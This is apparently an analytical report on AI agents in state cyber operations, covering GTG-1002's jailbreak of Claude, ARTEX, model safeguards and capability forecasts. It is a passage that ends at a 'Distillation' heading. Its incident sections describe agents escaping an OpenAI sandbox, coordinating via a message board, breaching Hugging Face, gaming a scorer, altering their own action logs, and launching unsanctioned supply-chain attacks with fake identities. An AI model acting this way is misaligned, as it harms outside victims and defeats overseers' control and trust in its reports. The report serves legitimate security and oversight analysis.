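Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work overall. It inferred this from the pattern and speed of the requests, which at times reached several per second. The estimate presumably leaves out the time the group spent building its framework, since Anthropic could not have seen most of that work. It also measures only effort, so it doesn't reflect the importance of what the people did, which was to choose the targets and make the riskiest decisions.

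Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret. Operators can test a password by trying it, but someone has to read a stolen document to learn that it is worthless. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

GTG-1002's success rate was also modest, at about one target in six if "a handful" means five. Its agent system was private, but most of the parts were public. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and most of its own programming went into connecting them.

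The group was easy to stop because it rented the model from Anthropic. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them and warned the victims. It could not see what the group did with other companies' models or with models the group ran on its own computers.

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, the model involved. Its report does not name the victims or explain how it identified the attackers as Chinese and state-sponsored. The account of what Claude did is probably reliable, because Anthropic had the records of its own service. The attribution is harder for outsiders to assess.

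### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported an autonomous AI attack on an Asian government, based on research by the Israeli security company Dream. Good evidence shows that the attack happened, but the claims that it was fully autonomous and that a state carried it out are not well supported.

Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* reports Dream's findings that the campaign lasted four days in early July, with up to eight agents working at once. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. When one method failed, the system had another agent search the internet and work out an alternative.

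The agents then targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream has not reported a successful break-in at any of them, according to Inc. Russia.

The attackers built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two general-purpose agent programs that anyone can download. Dream could not tell which model they used. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test, much as GTG-1002 did.

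Dream did not name the victim. A day later, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that its agencies had come under AI-assisted attack in July, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. The ministry was probably describing the same campaign, since it also mentioned OpenClaw. But it said that the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents, which is the best evidence against full autonomy. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so the exact numbers still depend on Dream's own analysis.

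Security specialists objected to the word "autonomous" as well. In SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, called the attack "near-autonomous" because people had chosen the targets, set the objectives and assembled the software. A more useful test, which Denis Kuvshinov of the Russian company Positive Technologies proposed to Inc. Russia, is whether a person made decisions after the launch, such as which weakness to use or which server to enter next. By this test, GTG-1002 was clearly not autonomous. The published details are not enough to determine whether the Taiwan attack was.

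The evidence for state involvement is weaker. The operators wrote to each other in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Dream considers a connection to China highly probable but did not attribute the attack to a particular group or country. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas. A Chinese-speaking operator could work for an intelligence service, a contractor or a criminal gang.

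The scale of the attack also doesn't suggest that a state was behind it, because taking data from a government is no longer good evidence that an attacker has a government's resources. The agents used unprotected interfaces, weak passwords and configuration errors, and Inc. Russia found no sign of a previously unknown flaw. Trend Micro describes another group that compromised six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026 with the help of an AI agent.

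### State groups that download their agents

The clearest evidence that several states use agents concerns ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing (simulated attacks that companies commission to find their own weaknesses). A user called Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The operator picks the targets and the goal. One model breaks the goal into objectives that the program can check, "planner" and "worker" agents choose and carry out the steps, and a "reporter" agent writes up the results.

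Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that use ARTEX. Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese, Storm-0940 is aligned with the Chinese state, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) describes the sixth, Storm-3358, as financially motivated and based in Cambodia, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) lists it with the Chinese groups.

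The best-documented case is that of Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft holds responsible for a break-in at ConnectWise, a software supplier. ConnectWise agreed that a China-aligned group appeared to be behind it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), the group used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft cloud systems. Most attempts failed, but in several successful cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

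These attacks were fast but conspicuous. Between 10 and 14 October, Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in to 327 accounts, or about 460 per account. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) quotes Microsoft's finding that ARTEX adds no new attack techniques. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of requests stand out in network logs.

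Eight months earlier, in March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) had described a much more limited kind of misuse. Most malicious users still wanted text, code or media, such as phishing messages or help with malware. People controlled the targeting and decided when to use the results.

Several governments reported attacks in the autumn of 2026, but the evidence of AI use varies:

| Target | Date | Evidence of AI use |
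| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | First detected 22 October | The Commission called the campaign AI-generated, and the EU's cybersecurity service reportedly detected ARTEX |
| UK welfare and pensions department | Late November | Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack |
| Canada's export permit system | Discovered 25 November | The government said the wider activity appeared to involve AI-enabled tools |
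| US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network | Late November | None reported |
| Czech online government services | Weekend of 28 November | None reported |

The table draws on Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) and WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Neither outlet reports that any government blamed a particular state. Canada did not identify its attackers, say whether they took any information, or connect its case to the European and British ones.

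Detecting ARTEX does not identify the attacker either, because both state groups and extortion gangs use ARTEX and similar programs. Its author withdrew the code in October, but other developers had already copied it, and more than 130 variants were circulating by late November. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous incidents" involving these programs at federal, state and local bodies.

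A state that uses ARTEX may also have a better agent of its own. Public software is free and makes its user harder to identify, so an intelligence service might reserve its own agent for targets that justify the risk of exposing it.

### What governments disclose about their own agents

Governments are more open about defensive agents than offensive ones. The UK is planning Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive agents. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* summarises the NCSC's description of the system, in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses in systems and "blue" agents would defend them in real time.

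An agent that finds weaknesses in British systems could probably find them in foreign ones, so the public plan implies some offensive skill. The plan does not show how good the agents are or whether Britain uses similar ones abroad.

The NCSC expects defence to be harder to automate than attack. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders risk breaking the systems they protect. He wants defenders to start by using agents for low-risk actions, such as advising a person. An attacker has much less reason to care if an agent crashes someone else's server. A state could therefore have a capable attacking agent years before it trusts a similar one to defend its own networks.

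The NCSC also expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The forecast may be based on secret intelligence, which readers can't check. The agency also has an interest in persuading companies to improve their security.

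The best information on a hostile state's own set-up comes from Genians, a security company. Inc. Russia reports that Genians found a private AI system belonging to Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group. Kimsuky had software for running models on its own computers, searching its own documents with them and building agents. It could analyse data, write malware and prepare phishing messages without sending anything to an outside AI service. Running its own system protects Kimsuky from the kind of account ban that stopped GTG-1002, but limits it to models it can download or otherwise obtain.

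### Are states ahead?

States have several things that buyers of public agents lack, including knowledge of secret vulnerabilities. Suppose an attack would take an expert 20 hours, including 12 to find a way in. An agent that starts with an exploit for an unknown flaw only has to do the work that would take the expert the other eight hours, so a weaker model may be good enough.

Intelligence services also have information about their targets from earlier espionage, such as network diagrams, staff lists and stolen passwords. They can use it to build a realistic private copy of a target's network, where an agent can practice the attack and fail many times without being noticed. The operators can then save the method that worked and use it in the real attack. Skilled operators also help by catching findings the agent has made up and deciding when it should stop.

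More money also pays for more attempts. On RAND's scale of hacking operations, an ordinary operation by a leading state has up to 100 people and $10 million. AISI recorded a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range. At that cost, $10 million would pay for almost 60,000 runs.

The same budget would not train a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing power for GPT-4, a 2023 model, already cost about five times as much. The most capable states can spend up to $1 billion on a top-priority operation, according to RAND, but they would also need large numbers of advanced chips and people who know how to train such a model, and a few companies have most of both. A secret programme would have to recruit some of the world's most sought-after engineers and forbid them to publish.

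GTG-1002's choice of model supports this view. By renting Claude, the group let an American company see its targets and methods. A professional espionage group would normally avoid that, so GTG-1002 probably had no private model as good for the job. But this is evidence about only one group in September 2025. China has many hacking groups and contractors, and the one Anthropic caught may not have had access to the country's best system.

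States also differ in their access to frontier models. A government with frontier AI companies on its territory may get their models before the public does. North Korea cannot expect that, so it has to download models, rent access under a false identity or steal them.

There is little reason to think that any state has secretly trained a general-purpose model well ahead of the companies' best. It is much more plausible that a few states can get more out of a similar model against a particular target, because their intelligence services already had the necessary data, exploits and operators. The size of that advantage is unknown.

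### Estimating a system that outsiders cannot test

Analysts can estimate what state-built agents can do by studying known incidents, testing public models with the safeguards off, adding up a state's chips and staff, or extrapolating from public trends. Each method tends to err in a predictable direction.

Known incidents are the most direct evidence, but they overrepresent noisy and careless attackers. Dream learned of the Taiwan campaign because someone had accidentally left a 160-megabyte archive of the agents' files online. Suppose that states run 80 noisy operations and 20 quiet ones, and that investigators discover half of the noisy ones but only one in twenty of the quiet ones. Investigators would then know of 40 noisy operations and one quiet one, so quiet operations would make up only about 2% of known cases despite being 20% of the total.

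The choice of model creates a similar bias. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but ARTEX works with almost any model, including downloaded ones with their protections removed. Infobae reports Microsoft's warning that no single company's records therefore cover ARTEX's use. Known cases probably make state agents look more dependent on commercial models than they are.

Incident reports can exaggerate as well. Investigators often infer the use of AI from an attack's speed, but ordinary automated tools are also fast. Many of the companies that publish these reports sell protection against the attacks they describe.

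Tests of public models give a better idea of what is technically possible. When AISI switched off the Astra models' hacking safeguards, it measured roughly what a state could do with the same models and a simple scaffold. The results may understate what a state could do, because they leave out its private tools and data. They may also overstate it, because nobody was defending the test network and a state would first have to get the model without its safeguards. That is easy with an open-weight model, but with a closed one the state would have to bypass the safeguards, steal the model or get the developer's help.

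Counting a country's chips and staff works best for ruling out capabilities. A country without a very large number of advanced chips cannot have trained a frontier model on its own territory, but it may still have an excellent agent. This method would have missed GTG-1002, the best-documented state agent, which needed hardly any chips of its own because the model ran on Anthropic's computers.

Inputs are also a poor guide to results. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams with equal budgets got very different scores. Large data centres serve many purposes, and contractors who don't appear on a government payroll do much of some states' hacking. Estimates based on visible resources can therefore overrate wasteful programmes and underrate small, skilled ones.

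### Extrapolating to a fully autonomous attacker

Researchers can extrapolate from the measured growth of public models to calculate when those models will reach some threshold. In a 2026 report, researchers did this for what they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. A HACCA could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. At a minimum, it would match what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million.

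Besides hacking, a HACCA would have to set up and run its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, obtain computing power and money, avoid detection and shutdown, and improve its methods when defenders adapt. GTG-1002's system was far from meeting these requirements. People approved its main steps, and it lost access to Claude when Anthropic closed the accounts. GPT-6.2 Astra did not have to show these skills on Zero Energy, because AISI supplied the computers and nobody tried to shut it down.

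The researchers set a rough threshold of a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person a month of working time, or about 192 hours. They started from METR's finding that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could complete software tasks that take a person 6 hours and 34 minutes, and from AISI's figure of 1 hour and 20 minutes for hacking, which probably dates from the middle of 2025.

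For software, going from the starting length of 6.57 hours to 192 hours takes log₂(192/6.57) = 4.9 doublings. At about seven months each, they would take 34 months, which gives a date in late 2028. Hacking needs 7.2 doublings at eight months each, which gives a date in spring 2030. The researchers call their range of 2028 to 2030 a suggestive sketch, not a precise forecast.

Faster trends bring the dates forward:

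| Starting point | Doublings needed | Original doubling time and date | Faster doubling time and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software, December 2025 | 4.9 | 7 months: late 2028 | 5.5 months: early 2028 |
| Hacking, mid-2025 | 7.2 | 8 months: spring 2030 | 4.7 months: spring 2028 |

The 5.5-month figure comes from Mozilla, and the 4.7-month figure is AISI's estimate from before the jump of April 2026. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling in six months in its own evaluations. That pace would put the hacking date in early 2029. With the same threshold and starting point, changing the doubling time can move that date by two years.

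The threshold is at least as uncertain. A 50% success rate is not enough for a step that an attacker can try only once. GPT-5.2's task length was 6 hours and 34 minutes at 50% reliability, but only 55 minutes at 80%. Closing that gap would take another 2.8 doublings, or 20 months at the original pace for software. If a HACCA needed to handle six-month tasks instead of one-month tasks, the researchers' dates would be about a year and a half later.

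The tests also largely omit some skills, such as staying hidden for months or coordinating many copies under attack. If a HACCA needs all of them, the skill that improves most slowly determines when one can be built. But an attacker who loses little from each failure can try many times and may not need a reliable agent, so serious harm could come earlier than the calculation suggests.

Even a perfect forecast based on public models would show only when the technology could make a HACCA possible, not what a state has. A state might reach that point sooner if it had a better private model, or later if it struggled to connect the model to its own tools.

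### How much of a lag could a state make up?

The same mathematics can show how private additions might offset a weaker model. Suppose that a state starts with a model L months behind the best public one, and that task length doubles every D months. The state's model can then complete tasks 2^(−L/D) times as long as the leader's. If better tools, data and scaffolding multiply this length by f, the ratio becomes f × 2^(−L/D). That is the ratio for an agent with a lag of

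L − D·log₂(f).

For example, a state might start with a downloadable model that is six months behind the best public agent, then make additions that double the length of the tasks it can complete. If the task length of the best public agents doubles every 4.7 months, the additions reduce the lag from 6 months to 1.3. If the best public agent can complete ten-hour tasks, the downloadable model alone can complete tasks of 4.1 hours, and the state's agent can complete tasks of 8.3 hours.

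These numbers are purely illustrative. Nobody has published f for a state's agent, and small changes to it matter a great deal:

| Gain in task length (f) | Task length doubles every 4.7 months | Task length doubles every 3 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no gain) | 6.0 months behind | 6.0 months behind |
| 1.5 | 3.3 months behind | 4.2 months behind |
| 2 | 1.3 months behind | 3.0 months behind |
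| 3 | 1.4 months ahead | 1.2 months behind |

The state matches public models when f equals 2^(L/D), which is about 2.4 with a doubling time of 4.7 months. When public models improve faster, the same additions equal fewer months of public progress, so a state would need larger ones to keep up.

The starting lag is uncertain too. Six months is within the usual range for open-weight models, but their lag tends to be longer on extended attacks, which matter most to an intelligence service. A state that had the best closed model without its safeguards would start with no lag, and doubling the model's task length would then put the state 4.7 months ahead.

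There is no good way yet to choose f. Most experiments on scaffolds and extra attempts report test scores, which do not convert neatly into task length. The gain also depends on the target. In the example of the 20-hour attack, the secret exploit reduced the work to eight hours. That is like an f of 2.5, which is enough to cancel the six-month lag. But the exploit works only against organisations that use the vulnerable software and have not yet patched it.

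The formula also assumes that the public agent stays as it is. If public developers add similar tools and multiply their agent's task length by g, the remaining lag becomes L − D·log₂(f/g). With f = 2 and g = 1.5, the lag is 4.0 months instead of 1.3. If both sides double their task length, the state is six months behind again. A better scaffold may therefore help a state only briefly. Stolen passwords, a copy of the target's network or a secret vulnerability can keep helping because the public agent's developers do not have them.

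## How do safeguards differ between public and private systems?

The developer of a public closed-weight model can refuse requests, monitor its customers, ban them, fix faults and withdraw the model. When a group runs a model on its own computers, only that group has these powers, and it may not want to use them. A state that builds an agent to break into foreign networks will not keep a filter that refuses hacking requests, but it still has to stop the agent from attacking the wrong network. OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026, when agents it was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in to its test.

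### Who can stop an agent?

| Power | Public closed-weight service | Restricted-access version | Open-weight model run privately | Agent on a state's own computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse a request | The model and the developer's filters | The same, but set to refuse less | The model, until its holder retrains it | Whatever the state leaves in place |
| Monitor use | Developer | Developer | Whoever runs it | The state |
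| Ban a user | Developer | Developer, which can also end its approval | Whoever runs it | The state, for its own staff |
| Correct a fault | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer, for everyone at once | Each holder separately | The state |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Developer | Nobody, once copies exist | The state |

A state that rents a model is subject to the developer's controls like any other customer, which is why Anthropic could cut off GTG-1002's access to Claude.

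On a public service, trained refusals are only one layer of protection. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its hacking safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Classifiers and later searches of OpenAI's records have to catch the rest. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk and looks at more of their activity at once.

These layers make misuse harder but do not rule it out. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they had examined by December 2025. But finding a general way around a model's rules took them several hours, up from minutes in an earlier model generation. On a closed service, a longer attack also gives the developer more time to notice it.

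A closed service is also easier to repair. In July 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that an attacker could sometimes have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. Because OpenAI runs the service, it can repair such a flaw for every customer without asking them to install anything.

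These checks can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards may pause tasks that have no obvious connection with hacking, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. Restricted access reduces this problem by replacing some refusals with checks on who the customer is. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI requires additional vetting before it gives a customer wider access to Astra's help with riskier security work. The developer can still monitor approved customers and cut them off, but it depends more on that monitoring because a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen account would meet fewer refusals than an ordinary user.

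### Why refusals don't last in open-weight models

DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards did little to impede UK AISI's hacking tests. The model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI could still complete its evaluation. AISI and CAISI likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network. They published this assessment four days before the weights were due to be released, so Kimi K3 was probably still running on a hosted service, where its developer could have added filters. Some models are therefore permissive because their developers chose to have them refuse less, not because their weights are open.

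These results show that Kimi K3 attempted the work without anyone having to switch off any safeguards. The American models ran without their outer filters, so the results do not compare refusal rates under equal conditions.

When a model can be downloaded, as with Mistral Large 4, the developer's own filters don't come with it. Refusals trained into the model do, but the developer can't rely on them. Training makes the model likely to refuse certain requests, but it usually leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in its parameters. Anyone who has the parameters can train the model further to make it more likely to answer. Many groups can afford this extra training, and they can work in private for as long as they like. Once one group succeeds, it can give the altered model to everyone else.

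A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this approach on open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. In October 2026, it reported that filtering was effective and selective but would not necessarily survive further training. Someone with the model's weights would still need the missing data and some idea of how to use it. Filtering is probably less suitable for hacking, because repairing faulty code takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

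Developers' loss of control over open-weight models has advantages for honest users. AISI points out that users can run these models without sending data to the developer, and that the developer cannot change or discontinue the version they depend on. A hospital might choose an open-weight model for these reasons. The same loss of control means the developer can't take the model away from a criminal.

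### Misuse and overreach are different problems

OpenAI delayed Astra because it worried about misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model. These risks call for different protections. Refusals, identity checks and account bans mainly protect against malicious users. To keep an agent within its instructions, its owner can isolate it from other networks, limit its passwords and permissions, monitor its actions, and require a person to approve risky steps.

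A company that tests its clients' defences needs an agent that will write exploits, so it has good reason to remove safeguards against misuse. But if that agent strays from a client's network into a supplier's, the company has committed a break-in. An intelligence service has the same problem, and a mistake could also expose the operation or damage an ally's systems.

Protections against misuse overlap with protections against an agent acting on its own, so removing one set can weaken the other. A classifier that blocks attacks does so whether a criminal asked for the attack or the agent came up with it. Someone who switches off the classifier so that an agent will hack on request also loses a barrier against attacks the agent starts without being told to.

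OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stops the task if it finds any. It may then ask customers using ChatGPT or Codex, its coding agent, to review the action. This monitoring is part of OpenAI's service, so a private builder who runs a downloaded model has to create a replacement.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, the test of whether agents can exploit software flaws they are given. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The agents could reach one shared server, Artifactory, to install software.

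*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model, which was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI employees used it, and the company did not intend to release it.

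OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the agents had been misusing Artifactory for two months:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Left messages for one another on Artifactory and used it to reach the internet | A team noticed some of this activity |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | An alert came the next day, but on-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
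| 4 July | Used the server so heavily that it went down | Took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 to 9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Did not detect it |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to stop the test and, on 20 July, to link it to Hugging Face |

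The first message on Artifactory came in May, when an agent that could not open a file it needed for a training task wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By July, the agents using the message board had become loosely organised. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some agents assigned work to others. About 700 took part in the attack.

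The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers by using passwords that people had accidentally exposed on the internet and exploiting flaws in the company's systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

The agents were instructed to use only the flaw specified in each task, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. But no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and they thought Hugging Face might have useful information. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked, because they had already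 found a way to produce the answers and were trying to make those answers look legitimate.

Training had encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that the research model was sometimes rewarded for exploiting weaknesses in its training environment, and that it did so more often as training went on. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the message board. A private builder who lets an agent reason longer about a hard problem may therefore also give it more time to find a forbidden solution.

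OpenAI says that its normal safeguards would have flagged the activity. In its preliminary experiments, the software and instructions that it uses for public products cut attempts to compromise outside systems by more than 99%. If this is right, a customer using GPT-5.6 Sol was much less likely to see such behaviour than OpenAI's own testers were. However, OpenAI ran these experiments after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how effective the safeguards were in their investigation.

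That investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI gave the three researchers about 1,300 transcripts, but it set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. It removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. Because there was so much material, the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They warn that they may have missed errors or deception in its analysis.

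Their findings also suggest that owners can't always trust their own logs. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made the record of their actions show a different command from the one they had run. Every example the researchers found was a small test meant to fool the scorer, not a person, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

Only OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by stopping the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Staff who investigated the June alert had linked the message board to ExploitGym, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognize its importance. Hugging Face had no way to switch off the agents, and until 20 July it didn't know whose they were.

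The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies before OpenAI published its full account of the case.

### How often do agents exceed their instructions?

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models would attack targets they had not been told to attack. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* describes simulations in which a model had to solve a difficult hacking challenge and could also reach what looked like open-source software projects on the internet. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people will install.

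AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the hacking classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an out-of-scope attack:

| Model | Complete supply-chain attacks |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra invented identities to deceive the projects' developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that Astra often considered the test's limits in its reasoning and then broke them anyway. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

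Unlike the older models, Astra often asked for permission before acting. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring an agent to ask permission therefore provides little protection unless someone reads the request and can refuse it.

Running an agent many times increases the chance of at least one unsanctioned attack. If each run independently had a 29.2% chance of one, the chance over ten runs would be about 97%. At 6.3% per run, it would be about 48%. These figures don't estimate the risk in ordinary use, because AISI chose situations likely to encourage attacks and removed safeguards that customers have. Astra may also have recognised that it was in a simulation and behaved worse than it would in reality. AISI thinks this could explain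 some of the attacks but still finds the behaviour concerning.

OpenAI's own test had produced the opposite ranking. OpenAI gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Based on this and other evidence, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to its developer's intentions.

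Both results can be correct. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident and had used lessons from it to improve Astra's safety. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of shortcut without learning to avoid others. AISI based its scenarios on other cases, including supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects. A builder therefore cannot take a single low rate as proof that an agent will respect its limits. AISI similarly notes that its own method can detect failures like those of earlier models but not entirely new ones.

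### Are state systems safer or more dangerous?

One view is that secrecy and urgency make state-built agents less safe. A secret programme cannot easily invite outsiders to examine its agents, and officials who fear that a rival is ahead may cut testing short. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, use the recent sandbox escapes to argue for independent oversight of frontier AI, which they say is now seen as a strategic national asset. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its servers, and a government in a crisis could be under more pressure than OpenAI was.

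Armed forces and intelligence services are used to controlling dangerous tools. They may require an officer to authorise each operation, test an agent on a copy of the target's network, and have lawyers check whom it may attack. Caution also serves their own interests, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions could reveal an operation that took years to prepare.

Authorisation and legal review are most useful before an operation begins, because approving a target doesn't keep the agent on it. During the operation, somebody has to see what the agent is doing and understand it quickly enough to intervene. GTG-1002's operators, for example, spent only minutes on stages that took Claude hours. Realistic testing would probably help more, if it includes impossible tasks and tempting but off-limits targets.

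Very little public evidence supports either view. No government is known to have published how often its offensive agents go beyond their assigned targets, or what happens when they do. Known attacks by state-linked groups provide more information about the attackers' methods than about any testing or legal review beforehand.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from AISI, a British government body that tests models and is not an intelligence agency. AISI reports that in 2026 it ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total. Some of the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had specified which networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But according to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions, AISI had also connected the agents to the live internet without explaining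 what they could do there. AISI later published an investigation into why another model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

The incident is evidence that official supervision and a written scope are not enough, since AISI has more experience testing such agents than most government bodies. It is weak evidence about military systems, which may have stricter controls or much looser ones. AISI also disclosed its mistake and changed its security, which a secret programme might not do.

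Secrecy could make an accident worse, even if it did not make one more likely. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out what had happened by comparing stolen passwords and other traces. But a government that recognised its own agent in a foreign victim's report might say nothing, and the victim would then have good reason to treat the accident as a deliberate attack.

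## How do others catch up with a private system?

A rival can catch up with a private system by doing its own research, downloading an open-weight model that has reached the same level, training on the system's outputs (distillation), stealing its weights, or copying the software and methods around it. Copied software can spread in days, while independent research usually takes months. Distillation was the most disputed of these methods in 2026, when American developers and security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. There is fairly good evidence that some of this copying happened, but nobody has shown how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it.

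### Independent research

A company that builds an equally good model by itself needs its own chips, data and engineers. All it gets from the private system is the knowledge that such a model is possible. That can save time, because the company no longer has to wonder whether an expensive approach will work.

Leading developers sometimes reach the same level of capability at almost the same time. In April 2026, while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which also showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. OpenAI must have started work on it well before anyone outside Anthropic knew about Mythos. A developer that holds back its best model can therefore lose its lead even if nobody copies its work.

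Companies with fewer chips have a harder time catching up. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that export restrictions have made computing power scarce in China and that Chinese firms have responded with innovations. One area of innovation is quantization, which means storing a model's parameters as less precise numbers. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan gives the example of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which uses 4-bit numbers. A trillion parameters take up half a terabyte at 4 bits, compared with two terabytes at 16 bits. American developers are working on quantization too, so it narrows the gap only if the Chinese companies are better at it.

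### Open-weight release

An open-weight release gives others a finished model. They need hardware or a hosting company and have to supply tools and any filters outside the model, but they don't have to repeat the research. Downloading the model takes hours, but developers usually take four to seven months after the best closed model to publish an open one that is good enough. Some developers also sell access before they release the weights. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

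People who use open models don't have to train a frontier model themselves, and many builders take this route. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, cites an estimate that Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models also let Chinese firms use AI cheaply in factories, logistics and robotics.

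People who rely on downloadable models depend on developers choosing to give them away. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, these users would keep what they had but fall further behind with every new closed model.

### Distillation

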